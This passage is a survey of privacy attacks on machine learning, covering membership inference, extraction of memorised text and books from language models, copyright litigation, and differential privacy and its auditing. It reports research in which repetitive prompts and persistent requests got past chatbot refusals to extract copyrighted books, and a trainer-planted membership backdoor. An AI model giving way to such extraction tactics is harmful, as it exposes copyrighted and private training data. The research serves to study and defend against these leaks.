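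The best version of this attack found 85% of CIFAR-10 members at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 97% for the likelihood-ratio attack and 23% for an earlier method that also needs only one model. These rates are so high because Rita and colleagues deliberately gave the tested photos wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. The best version uses a copy of the model saved early in training, which an outsider would rarely have, so it is more useful to developers checking their own models for leaks.

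### Which records are exposed

A model learns what an ordinary frog looks like from thousands of photos, so removing one of them hardly changes its confidence in that photo. An unusual record has few others like it, and the model's confidence in it depends much more on whether it was in the training set. Carlini and colleagues measure this as

exposure = |average in − average out| / (standard deviation in + standard deviation out)

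The record in the worked example has an exposure of 1, while most CIFAR-10 photos have an exposure close to 0. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 photos from another collection to the training set, the added photos were more exposed than the original ones, and photos with random labels were far more exposed. Shokri and colleagues found that their attack was generally less precise for classes with more training records. People from small minorities can be at greater risk because the training set contains fewer records like theirs.

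Overfitting makes all records easier to identify, but the usual measure of it, the gap between training and test accuracy, can be misleading. Carlini and colleagues found one model that was 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same gap. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, suggest comparing losses instead. Their standard CIFAR-10 model was 99.9% accurate on training photos and 93.6% accurate on new ones, but its average loss was 71 times as high on the new photos. It labelled most new photos correctly, but with much less confidence.

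A model can also reveal who was in its training data without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues designed a training procedure that teaches a model secret responses to disguised versions of its training records. Anyone with the key can then test whether a record was used in training, while the model performs almost normally on everything else. Like the signature backdoor, this attack requires a dishonest trainer.

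### How well the attacks work in practice

Jebreel and Sánchez tested the likelihood-ratio attack on models trained with standard methods against overfitting, such as varying the training photos more. In some tests, they also used transfer learning, starting from a model already trained on a large image collection. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Accuracy on new photos | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
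|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 10.3% | 99% | 95% |
| With methods against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 91% | 67% |
| With these methods and transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.5% | 71% | 49% |

The precision figures are for a much stricter threshold, meant to allow only 0.001% false positives. At that threshold, the attack found 4% of members with standard training and less than 0.1% with transfer learning. The attacker had to set the threshold using shadow models, and it didn't always suit the target model, so precision varied widely between models. Transfer learning improved privacy without reducing accuracy in this experiment, but the test covered only the CIFAR-10 photos, not those used to pretrain the model.

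The attack also flagged a different set of photos after each training run. When Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the experiment with different random starting values, two runs had about half of the flagged photos in common, and all 12 had only 7.6% in common. A developer who removes the records flagged as vulnerable in a single test will therefore miss many others. Ranking all records by exposure gave more stable results.

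Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 attacks and concluded that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. When 10% of the records tested were members of the training set, the attacks reached 95% precision in only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset. No attack did so with a reasonable amount of computation against a model that was both accurate and not overfitted. Jebreel and colleagues add that an attacker who knows only part of a record can't be sure whose it is, unless the training data cover the whole population.

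Jebreel and colleagues seem to set too strict a limit on computation for small classifiers, because they count any attack that needs two extra models as computationally demanding. Precision of 95% is also more than some attackers need. Raising the estimated chance that someone was in a clinic's data from 1% to 17% doesn't prove that they were, but it could still do harm, and Jebreel and colleagues accept that such results can provide leads. Their point about overfitting is stronger, because better training weakened the attack so much, but not every operator trains that carefully. Carlini and colleagues also attacked published CIFAR-10 models that someone else had trained, and for one model they identified about 5% of the training set members at a 0.1% false positive rate.

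### What any accurate model reveals

An attacker can also use a model to learn about people who were never in its training data. Shokri and colleagues point out that if training uncovers a strong link between a visible trait and a genetic risk of disease, anyone can infer the risk for everybody with that trait, including people who withheld their own records. To measure how much a model leaks about its training data, researchers therefore have to compare the attacker's success on people in the data with success on other people from the same population.

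This comparison matters for attribute inference, in which the attacker knows part of a record and wants to infer the rest. Yeom and colleagues describe model inversion, a method by Matt Fredrikson and others. The attacker tries every possible value of the missing attribute, checks how well the model's prediction fits the known outcome, and considers how common each value is.

Suppose a patient takes 35 mg of a drug, and a dosing model predicts 30 mg for gene variant A and 36 mg for variant B, with a standard error of 3 mg. In the population, 70% of people have A and 30% have B. The attacker calculates

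A: 0.7 × e^(−5²/(2 × 3²)) = 0.17

B: 0.3 × e^(−1²/(2 × 3²)) = 0.28

The chance that the patient has variant B rises from 30% to 62%. But the calculation works just as well for a patient whose record was not in the training set, if the model is equally accurate for both. Yeom and colleagues therefore count only the difference in the attack's success between people in the training set and people outside it as leakage from the training data. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), the best black-box attack on census and hospital data was about as accurate as filling in the missing values from known correlations without using the model.

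An attacker can target the training data more directly by filling in the record's missing value with each possibility and testing whether each version was in the training data. Yeom and colleagues found that an attack based on membership inference could do much better than Fredrikson's method on heavily overfitted models.

In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues also used model inversion to reconstruct faces from a face recogniser, by searching for an image that the model confidently matches to a given name. This does not normally recover a training photo. When Shokri and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, they got unrecognisable images that at best vaguely resembled the average of a class. Inversion reveals more from a face recogniser because each class is one person, so even an average can look like that person. Any model that recognises someone's face well must contain some information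 about what they look like.

Property inference reveals properties of the training data as a whole. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) gives the example of the proportion of women in a smile-detection dataset. *Lessons Learned* (2022) describes a white-box attack. The attacker trains some shadow models on data with the property and others on data without it, then trains a classifier to tell them apart by their weights. The attacker applies this classifier to the target model's weights to infer which kind of data it was probably trained on. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes a variant that tests whether a subgroup appears in the data at all.

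A property of the training data can be a secret even if it identifies nobody. Carlini and colleagues mention that a classifier trained on computer logs could reveal whether the computers had been patched against two well-known processor flaws. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is usually not much of a threat to individuals. The exception is federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. If one participant's data concern only one or a few people, a property of that dataset is also a fact about them.

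## What language models reveal about their training data

Developers pretrain a language model on most of its text only once or a few times, among a vast number of other documents, whereas they usually train an image classifier on the same photos dozens of times. A single document therefore changes the language model very little, and membership inference, which depends on such changes, mostly fails. But language models can leak training data in a way that a spam filter cannot, because they output text. They sometimes reproduce passages word for word, and in a few cases whole books.

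### Why the signal is weak

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on the open Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so the researchers knew which texts were members, meaning part of the training data. They measured success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

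The best of the five attacks compared Pythia's loss on a text with that of another language model, because some texts are easier to predict than others. It scored 0.558 against the largest model on a sample of the whole Pile. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any type of text except computer code.

Duan and colleagues found several reasons for this. The attacks worked best early in training, when a model had seen little data for its size, and then gradually got worse. They improved when a model went through the same data several times. Members and non-members also overlap in wording, because people quote each other and reuse phrases. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia text outside the training set also occurred in the training data, and for computer code the figure was 77%. Changing a few words of a training text often made the attacks classify it as a non-member, even though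 the changed text might still contain a private fact.

These attacks used little compute, so a stronger one might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried the likelihood-ratio attack, which compares the target model with shadow models trained with and without the text being tested. They trained more than 4,000 models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a collection of web pages, and used 128 shadow models for each main attack.

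When they trained each model once on the standard amount of data for its size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.592 for the smallest model, 0.699 for one with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repeating data raised the AUC. A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 after two passes through half of it, with the same total number of training tokens. Ten passes raised the AUC for a larger model from 0.573 to 0.797.

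The attack was often wrong even about the texts it rated most likely to be in a model's training set. For one model, 713 of the 1,000 highest-rated texts were members, in a test where half of all candidates were. If only 1% of candidates had been members, the same error rates would mean that about 2.4% of the flagged texts were members.

No outsider could afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model, so these results roughly indicate the most that cheaper attacks could achieve. They may not hold for much larger models. Larger models were easier to attack when trained on the same amount of data, but developers usually train larger models on more data.

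### Attacks that detect the date

Some researchers have reported much better results, often because their members and non-members differed in some way besides membership. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. An article about an event in February 2023 is therefore easy to classify without querying the language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a simple classifier that only counted words, and never queried the language model, identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%. It did far better than the best attack proposed on that benchmark.

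Cleaning the data can cause the same problem. Duan and colleagues also built test sets in which they removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, to make members and non-members easier to tell apart. But they could not clean the members the same way, so the two groups no longer came from the same distribution. On some of these sets, a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.86. Removing overlapping text from the non-members tends to make attacks look better, so this flaw does not undermine the finding that attacks mostly fail.

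*CheckMIABench* avoids both problems by using the order of a model's training data. Pythia's developers shuffled the texts before training and published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at various points during training. Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. Texts used before that step are members, and texts not yet used are non-members. Because of the shuffling, the two groups don't differ systematically in date, source or cleaning. Four kinds of classifier given only the texts scored between 0.490 and 0.505 when the researchers checked this.

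They then ran six published attacks on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUC ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and no result was significantly above 0.5. The standard error was about 0.013, so the test could easily miss a true AUC of 0.52. The results therefore rule out a useful attack on single texts, but not a faint signal. They didn't run the likelihood-ratio attack, which would have required pretraining many more models.

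### Fine-tuned models, tokenizers and whole collections

The *Pop Quiz Attack*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), has a much higher average AUC of 0.873, and its targets include GPT-4o. For each record, GPT-4 writes four multiple-choice questions, such as who wrote an article or how viewers rated a film. If the target answers at least two correctly, the attacker calls the record a member. (With four options per question, random answers would pass 26% of the time.)

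This experiment doesn't have the date problem, because members and non-members came from the same four datasets. But the researchers had fine-tuned the target models on the members, with 100 or 200 passes over the data for the open models. The result shows that intensive fine-tuning on a small dataset leaks membership, but it provides almost no evidence about text used only once in pretraining. A quiz would also be less reliable for pretraining data, because a model can learn the same fact from many sources.

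*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, by Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), is a better guide to ordinary fine-tuning. Before designing their attack, they trained a model three times on 10,000 texts and compared its loss on each token with the original model's. The largest improvements came from specialist terms that occur throughout the dataset, so these improvements were about as common in texts the model hadn't been trained on as in those it had. A few such terms can dominate an average over the whole text. The attack therefore compares the two models on many short stretches of text and counts how often the fine-tuned one does better.

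Across eleven datasets, this attack achieved an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%. The attacker needs the loss for every token. Anyone who can download the model can get these losses, but some commercial interfaces don't provide them. For a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient letters, this attack is a greater concern than any that works on pretraining data.

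An attacker can also examine the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the strings that occur together most often in a sample of text, usually from the pretraining data. Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can check their bills. OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained shadow tokenizers, which takes little compute, and looked for tokens that appear in the vocabulary only if a particular dataset was in the training data. The attack had an AUC of 0.771 against a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens. It can identify whole datasets, such as the posts from one website, but not single texts.

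Testing many documents together also helps against the models themselves. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that attacks on language models work only in this way. Faint signals add up. If the scores follow a bell curve and the documents are independent, then

AUC for n documents = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one document))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An attack with an AUC of 0.52 on one document would reach 0.69 on a collection of 100 and 0.94 on a collection of 1,000. Unfortunately, a small difference in date or style between the collections adds up in exactly the same way, so a fair comparison matters even more here.

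### Why membership inference is poor evidence in court

Writers and publishers who sue AI companies want to prove that a model was trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference can't supply this proof, however good the attacks become. A court would need to know the false positive rate, which here is the probability that the test would flag the text if the model had been trained without it. Measuring that rate would mean retraining the model many times without the text. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and they couldn't afford the retraining.

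Zhang and colleagues examine the substitutes that other researchers have proposed and reject all of them. Texts published after training differ from older texts because of their date. Texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date are more alike, but the developer may have copied the website a year earlier, in which case none of them were in the training data. The test also would not show whether the model was trained on older texts.

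A publisher could instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues explain the flaw in this test by imagining that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that the first book could just as easily have been about Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the book would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because the book's publication led to reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia articles full of that name. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book does not show that the developer trained it on the book, though some authors have used this ability as evidence against OpenAI.

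They suggest three kinds of evidence that would hold up better. One is a random string that the publisher plants in advance. The publisher draws it from a large set of possible strings, hides it in a web page's code, and keeps the others secret. Later the publisher ranks all the strings by the model's loss. If the model didn't train on the planted string, that string is equally likely to have any rank, so

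false positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and k is the lowest position in the ranking that still counts as a detection. If the planted string is among the top 10 of 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 1%, and nobody has to know anything about how the developer trained the model.

This test works only for text that the publisher has not yet released, and it requires access to the model's losses. The string also has to survive the developer's data cleaning, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting pages with a language model removes nearly all random text. The test can therefore miss text that the developer did use, but a positive result is good evidence of use.

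A publisher who generates text with a language model can watermark the text with a secret statistical preference for certain words. A model trained on this text picks up traces of the preference, which are detectable even if only 5% of its training text is watermarked.

The third kind of evidence is to make the model output the text itself. Here Zhang and colleagues estimate that

false positive rate ≲ prompts tried / plausible continuations

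A model is very unlikely to produce a long, unusual passage by chance, because the passage has an enormous number of plausible alternatives. This estimate simplifies by assuming that all the alternatives are equally likely, but the probability would be tiny even if that assumption were quite inaccurate.

### Measuring memorisation

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) distinguish memorisation from extraction in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. A model has memorised a text if someone can reconstruct it from the model by any means. Extraction is the narrower case in which the model outputs the text.

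A text can be identifiable as a member without being extractable. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the texts that their attack had correctly identified as members with the most confidence. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability of the next 50. For the easiest text it was about 1 in 100,000. The number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of success is

n = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − p)

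which comes to about 230,000. Their test used a model with only 140 million parameters that had seen each text once, so it doesn't show how much larger models memorise.

The usual test for extraction also splits 100 tokens of training text in half. The tester enters the first half, lets the model choose the most probable token at each step, and checks whether the output matches the second half exactly. But chatbots normally choose among probable tokens at random, so this yes-or-no test can miss text that they would output some of the time. Cooper and colleagues therefore multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens:

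p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, its probability of generating the whole passage, p, is about 0.5%, or one success in about 200 attempts. The researchers count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Testers can calculate p without repeated attempts, because running the model once on the passage gives all 50 probabilities.

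To check for false positives, researchers tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In the example they describe in detail, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed the probability threshold. The most probable remaining passage was 13 orders of magnitude below it.

Extraction proves that a passage was in the training data, but not which copy the model learned from. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce a few parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These parts were passages widely quoted online, including lines from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama.

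Repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that appear on many websites. Larger models tend to memorise more, though not of every book. Longer prompts make memorised text easier to extract, but don't change what a model has memorised. With 50-token prompts, about 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. With 800-token prompts, nearly 80% was extractable.

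### From scattered passages to whole books

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and others had a model generate a very large number of texts. They used membership inference to pick out the texts that seemed most likely to come from the training data, then checked those with more laborious methods. A rough attack was good enough because false positives only meant some extra checking.

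In 2023 Milad Nasr and others extracted training text from ChatGPT, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Extracting books from production language models*. A simple, repetitive prompt got around ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI hadn't published the training data, so Nasr's team counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection resembling what the company had probably used.

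Such studies usually reported averages over random passages, which were low. Cooper and colleagues found that about 0.6% of the passages they sampled from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. But the same model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books, moving through each book ten characters at a time. They chose half of the books at random and the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. The table shows how much of two books lies in passages that a model would output with at least the given probability after a 50-token prompt. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was among the authors suing Meta.

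| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which includes both books. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim* in that most models had memorised little of them. Memorisation also varied widely between models of similar size. At the 0.1% threshold, 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4% from DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 6% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B.

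Extracting a book in pieces like this requires using about half of the book as prompts. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to extract the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few characters of chapter one. The model generated 50 tokens at a time, with its own output used as the next prompt. It tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

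Commercial chatbots are harder to test because companies train them to refuse such requests and may filter their output. Ahmed and colleagues gave four of them the opening words of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. The table shows their best run for the first *Harry Potter* book.

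| Model | Share of the book extracted | Refusals to overcome at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect its safeguards more than how much it had memorised. They tried 13 books, mostly chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. However, they extracted nearly all of four books from Claude, including two still in copyright.

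These experiments took place in August and September 2025. In December, 90 days after the researchers warned the companies, the method still worked on some of the systems.

Famous novels are a poor guide to the risk for private documents, because the web contains many copies of them and quotations from them. An email that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be extractable. But the low average doesn't guarantee that such an email is safe, just as it didn't indicate the risk for *1984*.

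### Is memorised text a copy?

The book experiments showed that Llama 3.1 70B contains enough information to reproduce one novel almost perfectly but hardly any of another, although it trained on both. This contradicts both sides' descriptions of language models in copyright cases. Authors tend to describe the models as copying machines, while AI companies say that they contain only statistical correlations.

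In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, an organisation that manages music rights in Germany. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that memorised text can be an infringing copy both inside the model and in its output. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026.

Two US decisions, *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, dealt mainly with training and outputs. Both courts held, with limits, that training a language model can be fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Both also noted that the authors who sued had not presented convincing evidence that the models reproduced their books. Such evidence would have been hard to find for many of the authors suing Meta. Cooper and colleagues could extract hardly any text from most of these authors' books, although Ta-Nehisi Coates's was an exception.

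Cooper and colleagues think some models could legally count as derivative works of some books. US law doesn't require a derivative work to contain the whole original, only a substantial amount of its protected expression. They add that courts had not been receptive to this argument so far, and that fair use might protect the model anyway, especially if it runs on the company's own computers and outputs only new text.

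That defence is weaker for a company that publishes its model's weights, because every download could count as distributing a copy. Damages set by US law can reach $150,000 per work, and a court can order the destruction of infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones. They would rather lawmakers consider whether a developer made choices known to increase memorisation, such as deliberately duplicating particular books in the training data.

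They also doubt that authors can sue over memorisation as a group. Members of a US class action must have suffered a common injury, but a model may have memorised one author's book and almost nothing of another's.

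## Differential privacy and other limits on leakage

A bank or hospital that trains a model on private records may want a guarantee for each person, not just a low average risk. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change the trained model. The limit holds for every record, however unusual, and against every attack, including those not yet invented.

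### The definition

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Suppose a bank's dataset D contains Anna's loan application, and D′ is the same dataset without it. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets that differ by one record and every set S of possible models,

P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

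Adding Anna's application can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. The same must hold when D and D′ swap places. Researchers call ε the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. They usually set δ to about one divided by the number of records, or less.

The guarantee does not hide what a model learns about people in general, because the model would learn that without Anna's record too.

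### What an attacker can still find out

Now let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to say "Anna's record was in the training data". With D the attacker is right, so the probability on the left is the true positive rate. With D′ the attacker is wrong, so the probability on the right is the false positive rate. The definition then becomes a limit on membership inference:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

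The table applies this to an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ.

| ε | e^ε | Most members the attacker can find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no useful limit |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which rules out nothing. It only starts to restrict attackers whose false positive rate is below about 1 in 3,000. (Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 that is 99.97%.)

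Measured leakage is often far lower than this. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four language models with one to two billion parameters on data that included planted email addresses and phone numbers. At ε = 3, 5 or 8, their membership attack did no better than guessing, and they could not get the models to output any of the planted values.

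A model may leak less than its proven ε allows, partly because the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible dataset and record. As Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, the standard proofs also assume an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model, while a real one usually sees only the final version or its answers. The calculation can also overestimate ε. But researchers have built attacks that come within 30% of the proven ε in a broad range of settings, including some where they saw only the final model. An operator therefore can't assume that a proven ε of 8 means the actual value is close to 1.

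### Private gradient descent

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is a modified form of gradient descent called DP-SGD. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, write it out roughly as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch, in which each record has the same small probability q of being included.
2. It computes the gradient, meaning the list of slopes of the loss, separately for each record in the batch.
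3. If a gradient is longer than a limit c, the program scales it down to length c. This is called clipping.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise to every slope. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ × c.
5. It moves the weights a small step against the noisy total.

In the first training step of the mail filter described at the start, the slopes were −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5. Their combined length is √(1.5² + 1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.87, so clipping with c = 1 shrinks them to −0.80, −0.53 and −0.27. If σ is also 1, the noise is typically about as large as the slopes, and the filter learns almost nothing from this one message. In a batch of 10,000 messages the noise is no larger, but slopes with the same sign can add up to thousands.

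The developer also has to keep track of the privacy budget, because every step reveals a little more. Steinke and colleagues give a simple approximation, on a different scale from ε:

privacy cost ≈ number of steps × q² / σ²

When this quantity, c, is small, an attacker in the membership game can be right at most about ½ + ¼√c of the time. With 1,000 steps, q = 1% and σ = 2, c is 0.025 and the limit is 54%. Privacy accounting software calculates this more exactly and converts the result to ε.

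Computing a separate gradient for each record takes more memory and time than ordinary training, which needs only the batch's total. Clipping reduces the influence of unusual records the most, which can affect small groups of people. The table shows Noor and colleagues' results for clipping with and without noise. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would score 33%.

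| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

The noise caused nearly all of the losses here, and clipping caused almost none. The losses are probably larger than they need to be, because Noor and colleagues used batches of only 64 examples for every kind of training.

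Differentially private training also makes image classifiers less accurate. According to Modi and colleagues, the best private models in a 2022 comparison classified 60% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly at an ε of about 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to pass 80%. Models trained without differential privacy exceed 99%.

Bigger batches reduce the accuracy loss but need more computing. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 778 million parameters to find the best way to use a fixed amount of computing. The best model with privacy is typically at least ten times smaller than the best model without it, and the computing this frees up is used for larger batches. Extra computing sometimes hardly helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε.

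### VaultGemma

Google used this research to build VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that it pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025) by the VaultGemma Team, gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, and each step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

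| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put the gap at roughly five years of progress. In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation. In the usual extraction test, on about a million training passages, it never produced the right continuation, even approximately. All the ordinary Gemma models they tested sometimes did.

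No larger model seems to have been pretrained this way since. A Google talk by McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, covers private fine-tuning, which takes much less compute but protects only the fine-tuning data. Private pretraining does not protect data used in later fine-tuning. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, it leaked 46% of the planted values that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

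VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to Sinha and McKenna, the model essentially doesn't learn a private fact that appears in a single sequence, but it can generally supply facts that appear in many. This follows from the definition. To compare a dataset that contains a phone number in five sequences with one that doesn't contain it, we have to apply the inequality five times, once for each sequence. The factor e² then becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which provides almost no protection.

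The guarantee can be weaker even for a document that appears only once on the web. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a short document with seven copies, the effective ε is 14.

Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when it is clear which data belong to which user. This would protect someone who mentions their own phone number in 50 emails, but not someone whose number is mentioned by 50 other people.

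A model trained with differential privacy also needs repetition to learn harmless facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned an older model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that were newer than its pretraining data. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about these topics were correct. The figure was 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with ε = 8, so there was no sign that the private model had learned anything from the AI articles. It still wrote full articles, but filled them with false statements. In further tests, private models learned a fact only if it occurred several times, and with a strict privacy budget they didn't learn it even then.

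### Auditing with planted records

A proof of privacy is worth little if the software doesn't do what the proof assumes. An auditor can check by planting a record, attacking the model and turning the membership limit around:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

An attack can disprove a claimed ε by showing that the true value is higher. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested a new training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 on handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models on the normal data and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled digit. Their attack reported the extra digit in 4,922 of the models trained on it and in 174 of the others, a ratio of about 28. An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.2. After allowing for chance, they were nearly certain that ε was above 2.79.

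The cause was a programming error that made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The method's developers accepted the finding and began fixing the code. Training about 1,000 models, which takes eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to disprove the claim.

Training a large model 1,000 times for an audit is impractical, so Steinke and colleagues use a single run and toss a coin for each of many records to decide whether to plant it in the training data. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, the auditor should guess at most about 73% of the coin tosses correctly, apart from luck. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proven ε of at most 4, they measured an ε of at least 1.8. Single-run audits are less sensitive than audits that use many runs, though. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), single-run audits gave results close to zero for models trained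 at ε = 1, whichever kind of record the auditors planted.

Some false privacy claims come from a shortcut in how training batches are chosen. The usual proofs assume that the program draws each batch at random. This is slow, so many developers shuffle the data and go through it in order, but still report the ε for random batches. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited a small classifier trained this way with a stated ε of 1. They measured 3.46 with batches of 100, which contradicts the claim, and 0.96 with batches of 1,000, which is consistent with it. Many of the violations they found required small batches and a powerful attacker.

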